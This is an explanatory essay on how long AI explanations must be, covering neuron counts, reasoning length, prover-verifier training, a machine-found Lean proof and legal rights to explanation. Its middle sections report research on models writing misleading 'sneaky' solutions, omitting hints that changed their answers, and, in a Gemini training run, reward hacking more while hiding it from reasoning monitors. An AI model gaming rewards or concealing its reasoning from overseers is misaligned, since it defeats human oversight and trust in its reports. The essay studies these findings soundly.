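Even if every neuron is readable, explaining one prediction may involve too many of them. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 open models with between 270 million and 35 billion weights. It measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to limit the rise in loss to 2.9%. These are the results for the four families of dense models.

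| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---:|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models need a smaller share of their neurons. In Gemma 3, the share fell from 37.9% to 21.5% as the models grew, but the total number of neurons rose 36-fold, so the number needed still rose about 20-fold. The mixture-of-experts model that Goodfire studied is unusually sparse, but it still needed 12% of its neurons when the count included a group that is always active, which Tigges and colleagues had left untouched.

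A complete account of how the largest Gemma model chose one token would contain hundreds of thousands of items, and the list has been getting longer as models grow. Not every explanation needs all the active neurons, since most of them may have little to do with the decision being explained. The length of this list also doesn't contradict the claim that single neurons are readable, which inneratom-ai has yet to test.

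No published result covers a frontier model in full. OpenAI's work covered one layer of GPT-4, which newer models have long since surpassed. Cammarata reports similar findings for Kimi K3, an open model with trillions of weights, but his detailed estimates are for a model with 32 billion. testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that outsiders don't know whether the neuron methods work on models whose designs are secret, though at least some of the methods probably do.

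## What happens when frontier models must explain themselves briefly

Outsiders who can't inspect a frontier model's neurons can still read what it writes. Many current models write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Someone who wants a short explanation could limit the length of this reasoning, require that it be easy to check, or leave it alone and ask for a summary afterwards.

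Limiting the length of a model's reasoning restricts what it can work out as well as what it can say. A language model does about the same amount of calculation for every token, and each token it writes becomes input for the next. A model that has to answer in ten tokens therefore has far fewer steps to solve a problem than one that can write a thousand. A summary written after the answer doesn't have this drawback, because the answer is already fixed.

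### How many tokens a problem needs

Lee, Che and Peng (2025), in *How Well do LLMs Compress Their Own Chain-of-Thought?*, tested 31 instructions that change the length of a model's reasoning, such as "be concise" or a word limit. The table shows some of their results on multiple-choice maths questions, with average token counts in brackets.

| Instruction | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Llama 3.3 70B |
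|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Give only the answer | 42% (10) | 48% (8) | 43% (20) |
| Think step by step | 81% (586) | 81% (324) | 74% (552) |
| Be concise | 80% (415) | 78% (227) | 77% (443) |
| Use only numbers or equations | 79% (222) | 77% (130) | 63% (304) |
| Don't use proper grammar | 79% (189) | 77% (173) | 68% (217) |
| Use only bullet points | 75% (185) | 76% (167) | 70% (194) |

Without reasoning, the models got fewer than half of the questions right. But GPT-4o lost only two points when it ignored grammar and wrote a third as many tokens. Under most instructions, each model's results fell close to a single curve of accuracy against length, so length mattered more than format. Llama followed its curve less closely than the other two.

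The shorter versions aren't necessarily easier to read. When told to abbreviate words, Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote things like "Slvng fr rdr f Z18". For GPT-4o, abbreviating also used more tokens than writing whole words in bad grammar (275 compared with 189) and was less accurate.

Lee and colleagues explain the curve with an idea they call token complexity. For a given model, each question i has a minimum length τᵢ, and

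the answer is correct if length ≥ τᵢ, and wrong otherwise

On one question, for example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet needed about 53 tokens, and the results for all but two of the 31 instructions fit the rule. Across models and problem sets, the rule correctly sorted about 90–97% of the answers. This is weaker evidence for the rule than it seems, because the researchers chose each threshold to fit the same answers they then sorted, and because any question that a model always gets right fits the rule automatically.

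The thresholds also imply how short the reasoning could be. Suppose three questions need 10, 50 and 400 tokens. A model that wrote exactly what each question needed would get all three right with an average of 153 tokens, whereas a single limit for all questions would have to be at least 400. By this calculation, GPT-4o could have reached its highest possible accuracy on the questions in the table with an average of 121 tokens, about a fifth of what it used when told to think step by step.

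To do that, the model would have to gauge in advance how hard each question is. Asking GPT-4o to estimate beforehand how many tokens it would need didn't help. A perfect check on the answer did, because the model could answer immediately and reason at length only if that answer was wrong. This brought the results close to the theoretical limit.

### Reasoning past the right answer

Those three models date from 2024, before long reasoning became standard. Newer models often write so much that cutting their reasoning short might make them more accurate.

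Guan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Pareto Frontiers of Optimal Reasoning Termination Methods for Overthinking*, looked for the best point to stop a model's reasoning. They gave six open models 963 questions in maths, science and programming, and collected 16 attempts at each question. They cut off each attempt's reasoning at many points and had the model answer 16 times from each point. The full reasoning averaged 8,281 tokens. On average, 64.3% of the tokens came after accuracy first peaked, and accuracy at the end was nine points below that peak.

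Some of that drop must be luck. A model that gets a question right half the time, wherever its reasoning stops, would still appear to lose accuracy by continuing. With 16 answers at each of 32 stopping points, the best point would show about 75% accuracy on average, so continuing to the end would look like a loss of about 25 points. This can't happen on questions that a model always gets right, which may be why the measured loss was only 1.8 points on a set of maths problems that these models mostly solve, compared with 17 points on a hard multiple-choice science test.

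The models still used many more tokens than they needed. With the best token limit for each question, they matched the accuracy of full reasoning with 35% of their usual tokens. With the best stopping point for each attempt, they needed only 14.2%, though luck probably affects this figure more. Nobody could know the best limits or stopping points in advance, and the practical stopping methods that Guan and colleagues tried did worse.

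*Thinking Past the Answer* (Caldarella, Talon and colleagues, 2026) measured how often models that reason about images could have answered correctly partway through their reasoning but ended up wrong. This happened on 24% of free-form questions and 11% of multiple-choice ones. Lucky guesses should be more common on multiple-choice questions, so the researchers conclude that the later reasoning caused these errors, though the free-form questions may also have been harder. Common early-stopping methods removed up to half of the harmless surplus reasoning but didn't prevent these reversals.

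The best length for a model's reasoning varies greatly with the difficulty of the problem. *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026) found that the ideal budget was about 1,000 tokens for the easiest level of a standard set of maths problems and about 7,500 for the hardest. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, that is about 750 words for an easy problem and more than 5,000 for a hard one. Even if reasoning were cut to its ideal length, it would still be too long for most people to check.

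Unusually long reasoning can also be a sign that a model is struggling. In *How Much Thinking is Enough?* (2026), DeepSeek-R1's accuracy on maths problems peaked at 93.3% for answers of medium length and fell to 44.4% for the longest tenth. But for Qwen3-30B-Thinking, the longest tenth were 84.4% correct, only a few points below its peak. A length limit that stops one model's failing attempts might therefore cut off useful reasoning in another.

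On some questions, the amount of reasoning hardly affects accuracy. *The Tasteful Agent* (2026) tested how well models choose between ways of continuing a long task when the better choice depends on how later work turns out. GPT-5.6 Sol was 0.2 points less accurate at the highest reasoning setting than at the lowest, while GPT-5.6 Luna was 2.2 points more accurate. The deciding evidence seems to appear only in the later work, so the models couldn't get it by reasoning longer beforehand.

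### Training a model to be easy to check

A person may be able to check a long solution with clear steps more easily than a short one that skips them. In 2024, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues at OpenAI tried to train a model directly to write solutions that people can check easily (*Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*). They used grade-school maths problems with known answers, a large language model to solve them (the prover) and a smaller one to judge the solutions (the verifier). Both models came from the GPT-4 family.

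1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones, using examples from the provers of earlier rounds.
2. The researchers tell the prover to be either "helpful" or "sneaky". A helpful prover earns a reward for a correct solution, and more if the verifier finds it convincing. A sneaky prover earns a reward for an incorrect solution, and more if the verifier believes it.
3. The researchers train a new verifier on the new solutions, and the process repeats.

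The sneaky prover is there to stop the helpful prover from convincing the verifier with empty persuasion. If the verifier accepts any solution that sounds confident, the sneaky prover will learn to write confident but wrong solutions, and the next verifier will learn to ignore confidence. Ideally, the verifier ends up accepting every correct solution from the helpful prover and rejecting every incorrect one from a sneaky prover.

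People with limited time also judged the solutions. As training went on, they became better at judging the helpful prover's solutions, even though only a small language model had rewarded clarity. They became worse at judging the sneaky prover's solutions, so the same training had also produced a model that was better at misleading people.

This clarity reduced accuracy. A prover rewarded only for correct answers solved about 80% of the problems, but its solutions looked unlike anything a person would write and were hard to evaluate. The prover from the game solved about 60%. Kirchner and colleagues call this difference a legibility tax, and it shrank in later rounds of training but didn't disappear.

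Kim and Lee (2026), in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*, attribute the legibility tax to training one model both to solve problems and to make its solutions checkable. They first trained a solver only to get the right answer, then trained a separate translator to rewrite its solutions so that a small verifier could check them, while keeping the solver's answer.

| Model | Accuracy on 1,024 new problems |
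|---|---:|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver alone | 57.0% |
| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Ordinary prover-verifier game | 22.3% |

The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time, so accuracy barely changed. Its solutions also became shorter and better organised over the rounds. If this holds up, the 20 points of accuracy that Kirchner and colleagues lost were mostly a result of their method rather than of making solutions readable.

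However, Kim and Lee used small models that were already old, and they didn't test whether people could check the solutions. The comparison may also exaggerate the benefit of a translator. The translator started from a finished solution, but the model in the ordinary game, as Kim and Lee acknowledge, couldn't reason before it wrote its proof. That may account for much of the model's poor result. If so, a model might avoid much of the loss of accuracy just by reasoning privately first.

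Neither method reveals how a model reached its answer. Kirchner and colleagues acknowledge that a legible solution lets people verify the answer while "ignoring how the prover reasoned about it". Kim and Lee call their translator faithful only in the sense that its answer matches the solver's. The translator could replace the solver's entire argument with a different one, as long as the answer stays the same and the verifier accepts it.

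### From 17 million lines to 76,000

A mathematical proof can be correct however its author found it. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with Claude, the company's AI. The proof was about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

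In *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), the communities that maintain Lean and its main mathematical library certified a proof of the hypothesis as correct. No person could read the whole proof, but checking it took only a day. Experts had already vetted the formal statement of the hypothesis. Dozens of people compiled the code, two independent tools confirmed that it proved exactly that statement, and several separately written programs checked the logic. To accept the result, people needed only to understand the statement and trust the checkers.

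Five days after the release, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) reports that this version also passed every check and that its theorems were word for word the same. The shorter proof therefore proved everything the original did, whereas Nagel's one-line rule for market returns captured only part of what the large model did.

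Sernau and colleagues also released an edition meant to be more readable. It has about 300,000 lines, four times as many as the compact one. A proof with more explanation and fewer tricks can be easier to follow even though it takes longer to read.

Even that is still far from an explanation a mathematician could absorb. Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has used three AI systems to help write a guide in ordinary mathematical language. By 22 November it was 265 pages long and incomplete. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, but reduces that inequality to 13 further claims, none of which it proves outright. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions of the original ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that the computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects it to take years to distil the ideas.

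The case shows that it may be best to shorten an argument after finding it. A limit of 76,000 lines from the start might have prevented the discovery, since the search seems to have needed a huge amount of intermediate material. But the shortening was safe only because anyone could rerun the checks. A bank that asks a language model to condense its reasons for refusing a loan has no such test, so a reader can't tell whether the condensed version left out the reason that mattered.

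### How often stated reasons leave out what mattered

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) describes a common way to measure such omissions. A model answers a multiple-choice question. Researchers then ask the question again with a hint that suggests an option the model didn't pick, such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is C". If the model switches to the suggested option, the hint probably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the written reasoning mentions the hint.

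In 2025, Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models several kinds of hints. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned it only 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek-R1's did 39% of the time. Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so lack of space wasn't the problem.

In other tests, researchers cut the reasoning short, insert a mistake or reword it, and see whether the answer changes. If the model gives the same answer after they delete most of its reasoning, the deleted part probably didn't determine the answer. According to the review of earlier work in *Lie to Me* (2026), faithfulness depends on the task and the structure of the reasoning as well as the model. One study found that reasoning models were much more faithful than ordinary ones, but it tested only hints that invited the model to agree with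 someone.

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* objects that reasoning can be faithful without mentioning the hint. A hint might lead a model to examine option C more closely and find a good argument for it. That argument would then be part of the cause of the answer, and reporting it without the hint would be incomplete but not false. A model can also mention a hint that had no influence on its answer, so checking whether the hint is mentioned can understate or overstate faithfulness.

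This is a good reason not to treat every omission as a made-up explanation. But someone relying on the explanation still needs to know about the hint. If an applicant's postcode changed a loan decision, a list of other true reasons doesn't show what determined the outcome.

A summary based only on a model's reasoning can't restore influences the reasoning left out, and it can leave out more. If the reasoning mentions an influence in 25% of cases and the summary keeps half of those mentions, readers learn about the influence in one case out of eight. *Lie to Me* also cites evidence that a model's draft reasoning may be more faithful than the answer users see. Like other after-the-fact explanations, a summary doesn't reduce the model's accuracy, but it can be wrong about what caused the answer.

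### Google's accidental penalty

Rewarding models for better explanations can fail to fix this, as an accident at Google shows. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google mistakenly also applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking is when a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

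According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), terms related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning over the course of training, while signs of hacking in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of hacks that the model carried out without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Someone monitoring the reasoning for hacking terms would have wrongly concluded that the model was behaving much better.

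Suppose there were 1,000 hacks at the start and the total also rose by 26%. Silent hacks would then have increased from 112 to about 459, and open ones would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. That drop would be too small to explain how much rarer hacking terms became, so the model must also have been using fewer of them when it did mention a hack.

The run was small and didn't lead to a production model. Google compared it with a similar run in which the reasoning was no longer visible to the part of the system that assigned rewards. Mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant in that second run, which is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. Google cites the episode as an example of why it doesn't penalise what its models write in their reasoning.

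The penalty was for content, so the episode doesn't show that a limit on length would have the same effect. It does show that a model trained until its reasons satisfy a reader may leave out the reasons the reader dislikes and still act on them. Models also differ in how well they can control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was better at this than any later model he had seen tested, and that nobody knew this when the model came out because the benchmark didn't exist yet.

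### When an answer can be checked without its history

These omissions matter less when people can check the answer itself. A proof is correct if it passes the checker, and a sum is correct if the steps add up, however the model reached them. It then makes sense to let the model reason for as long as it needs, and have it or another model produce a version that people or machines can check. Making answers checkable in this way reduces accuracy only a little, though the evidence for this outside formal mathematics comes from small models and easy problems. A tight limit on the reasoning would make hard answers less accurate without making them easier to check.

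Kirchner and colleagues suggest that correctness matters more than understanding when the stakes are high, but this isn't always true of predictions. The asthma rule fitted the hospitals' records and was still dangerous. When a language model recommends sending a patient home or refusing someone a loan, its answer may be impossible to check directly. People then need to know what determined it, whether or not the law entitles them to reasons.

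A short summary is least reliable in those cases. It doesn't change the decision's accuracy, but it may omit what decided it. Keeping the full reasoning for auditors, and not training the model to make that reasoning look good, preserves more of the evidence, but Chen and colleagues found that even the full reasoning usually left out the hint. Auditors can test for such influences without relying on the model's account by changing one fact, such as the applicant's postcode, and seeing whether the decision changes. This test takes many runs and finds only the influences that somebody thinks to look for. Sparse internals might one day let auditors look inside the model instead, but that would take much more computing.

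## What laws on automated decisions ask to be explained

European and American laws give people a right to reasons for some automated decisions. The main rules require a short account of the decision or of how the software works. Organisations are free to choose the model, which doesn't have to be sparse.

### The European right to an explanation

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, covers decisions that software makes alone and that seriously affect someone, such as an automatic refusal of credit. People can usually contest the decision, give their own view and ask for a human to intervene. They can also demand "meaningful information about the logic involved".

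The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice, explained that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (February 2025). A mobile phone company had refused a customer, known as CK, a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. Dun & Bradstreet told CK that it had given certain data about her "equal weighting" and sent her a score that showed very good credit, even though the assessment behind the refusal had apparently shown the opposite.

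An expert appointed by a Vienna court thought that CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value on each factor, and a list of scores that the same formula had produced over the surrounding year. The Court of Justice held instead that a company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" in a concise and intelligible form. Neither an algorithm nor a detailed description of every step meets this requirement, and a model's complexity doesn't excuse a company from explaining it. The judges added that, for a credit profile, it might be enough to tell people how far different data about them would have changed the result.

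The explanation therefore has to be short, and the words "actually applied" imply that it also has to be faithful. Meeting both requirements can restrict the choice of model. But the court didn't say what a company should do if its model is too complicated for any short explanation to be accurate.

A company can't refuse to explain an automated decision just by claiming a trade secret. It must give the disputed information to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person affected may see. The regulator or court may therefore be able to check the full formula even when that person gets only a summary.

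### Article 86 of the AI Act and its uncertain start

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act creates a separate *Right to explanation of individual decision-making*. It applies to most of the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, including credit assessment and recruitment. Someone harmed by a decision can ask the responsible organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of the main elements of the decision. Unlike the GDPR right, it also covers decisions that a person makes using the system's output. AlgoSoc, a research programme, still expects the new right to have limited practical effect, partly because the GDPR already provides a similar one.

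It is unclear when anyone can first use Article 86. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86*, an annotated copy of the law, gives the original start date as 2 August 2026. A few days before then, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) came into force and postponed several parts of the Act. For Annex III systems, the rules for classifying them as high-risk and the main duties that follow now start on 2 December 2027. The amendment doesn't change Article 86, so its start date appears to be the same. But the right depends on the high-risk classification, so the most natural reading is that it will have little or no effect before December 2027.

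Under the amended text, the Act will cover high-risk systems already in use by the new date only if their design later changes significantly, although public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. A bank that keeps its old credit model largely unchanged may therefore never have to give anyone an explanation under Article 86, but the GDPR would still apply to its fully automated refusals.

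### American rules on refusing credit

Regulation B, which the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) administers under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, has for decades required American lenders to give the specific, principal reasons for refusing credit. A lender can't simply say that the applicant's score was too low.

The CFPB's *Comment for 1002.9*, the official commentary on this rule, sets no fixed number of reasons but says that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually scored, and the lender can't leave out a principal one. The lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. For example, a notice may give "length of residence" without adding that the applicant's residence was too short.

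The CFPB later published two circulars on how this applies to complex models. *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022) states that lenders cannot use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons. In the second circular, from 2023, the CFPB warned lenders not to pick the closest reason on its sample form if that wasn't the real one.

Neither circular is in force, because the CFPB withdrew both on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). The mass withdrawal covered 67 documents, according to NCLC (2025), a consumer law organisation. The regulation and its commentary remain in force. The CFPB amended Regulation B in 2026, but the three major changes listed in Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* (2026) don't concern reasons for refusal. A lender that can't tell which inputs mattered therefore still seems to break the rule,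 even though the CFPB no longer says so explicitly.

### Software that advises doctors

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including some software. A 2016 law exempts software that gives recommendations to health professionals if it meets four criteria. One is that the professionals can review the basis for a recommendation themselves, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

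The FDA's current guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (29 January 2026), is not binding. It recommends that developers describe in plain language the general method (which can be machine learning), the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, "regardless of the complexity of the software". It also recommends giving doctors relevant information about the individual patient, including any missing data, with the most important details first to avoid overload.

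A short model doesn't automatically qualify for the exemption. The FDA excludes software for urgent decisions because doctors are unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. On that reading, a program that calculated a simple early warning score to trigger emergency care would count as a device, although a nurse could check the sum by hand. Software that analyses medical images is also a device, so neither Mirai nor the more readable AsymMirai qualifies. But a complicated model that estimates the risk of dying within a year of a lung transplant could qualify if it uses well-understood data and doctors have time to review the basis for its estimate.

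### A refused loan with 500 inputs and four reasons

Suppose a lender's model adds up points for 500 inputs, the pass mark is 600, and an applicant scores 560. One method the CFPB's commentary allows is to compare her points on each input with the average for people who only just passed. Suppose those people average 600 in total. She scores below their average on about 300 inputs, by 100 points in total, and above it on the other 200, by 60 points in total.

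The lender lists the four inputs with the largest shortfalls, which are 9, 7, 5 and 4 points. Together they account for 25 of the 100 points she lost. She lost the other 75 on nearly 300 inputs, about a quarter of a point on each.

These numbers are invented, and the share would vary with the model and the applicant. The table keeps the totals the same but spreads the lost points differently. The last column shows her score if she raised all four listed inputs to the average for applicants who barely passed.

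| How the 100 lost points are spread | Points covered by four reasons | New score |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equally over 300 inputs | About 1 | 561 |
| Differences on the 500 inputs follow a normal distribution | About 5 | 565 |
| As in the example | 25 | 585 |
| Mostly on four inputs | 70 | 630 |

Fixing all four would get her the loan only in the last case. In the first case there are no principal reasons, because the four listed matter no more than hundreds of others. A list of four reasons suits a sparse model much better. With the seven-leaf credit tree described earlier, for example, no decision can depend on more than six questions.

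The notice can still be useful. If it mentions card balances and her credit file includes a card that isn't hers, she can have the mistake corrected and apply again. She also learns which inputs to work on first. But she can't tell how many points she lost for each one or whether improving all four would be enough, and she won't learn of mistakes in inputs that aren't listed.

The list can also leave out an influence that the lender has split among many inputs. Suppose 50 of the unlisted inputs reflect where she lives, and each lowers her score by half a point. Together they take off 25 points, as much as the four stated reasons combined, but the notice doesn't mention her neighbourhood. If the lender grouped those inputs under one heading, her neighbourhood would be the first reason on the list. As with accuracy, how much a short list can cover depends on how the lender describes the inputs.

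Two lenders with identical models could lawfully give the same applicant different reasons, because the top four depend on the method used to choose them. The commentary also allows lenders to compare an applicant with the average of all applicants. Suppose she gets 8 points for savings, while people who just passed average 10 and all applicants average 20. Her shortfall is 2 points against people who just passed, too small to make the list, but 12 against all applicants, which could put savings at the top.

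The kind of answer the Court of Justice suggested would fill one of these gaps. The lender could tell her that she would have passed with card balances £3,000 lower and no new credit applications in the past year. It can check this by running the model again with those changes, however complicated the model is. She would know one way to pass, but not what else had counted against her. The lender would also choose which of many possible sets of changes to mention.

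### The case for and against these duties

The main argument for giving reasons is that people can't contest a decision they don't understand, and the Court of Justice justified the right in the same way. BEUC's *Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), from a European consumer group that campaigned for Article 86, adds that without explanations, organisations using obscure systems face too little scrutiny. CK's case supports both points, since the contradiction was discovered only because she asked for an explanation. It also shows that the remedy can be slow, as an Austrian court ruled in her favour in October 2019 and judges were still working out what the company had to tell her more than five years later.

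Correcting errors is probably the most reliable benefit of these notices, because a wrong entry in a credit file is worth fixing even if the notice leaves out most of what determined the score. Notices protect less well against discrimination. Consumer Compliance Outlook's *Advanced Topics in Adverse Action Notices Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act* argues that they help because lenders have to state their reasons. That works if the suspicious factor is one large input, but not if it is spread over 50 small ones. Finding such a pattern requires a regulator or auditor who can examine the whole model and many applicants.

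One argument against these duties is that a short explanation can reassure people too much. A list of four plausible reasons may make a decision look simpler and better founded than it was. The FDA warns of automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on a computer's suggestion, and says it gets worse when people are in a hurry. This is evidence that people trust automated advice too readily, but not that explanations increase that trust. The danger is greater with language models, because the explanations they generate often omit what changed their answer. A lender that copied such an explanation into a refusal notice could break the accuracy rule without knowing it.

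The laws don't require lenders to use less accurate models, but lenders might choose them to be sure of complying. Often they don't need to, as with the 500-input model. Its points add up, so the lender can calculate the four largest shortfalls exactly, however long the full list is. Lenders have more reason to switch when inputs interact in complicated ways or a language model makes the decision, because they may then have no reliable way to identify the principal reasons. A simpler model predicts just as well in some cases, such as on FICO's credit data, but switching to one could lead to more wrong decisions elsewhere.

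The FDA's approach puts less pressure on developers to give up accuracy. If doctors can't check a developer's software, the developer loses the exemption and has to meet the rules for medical devices, but doesn't have to switch to a weaker model.
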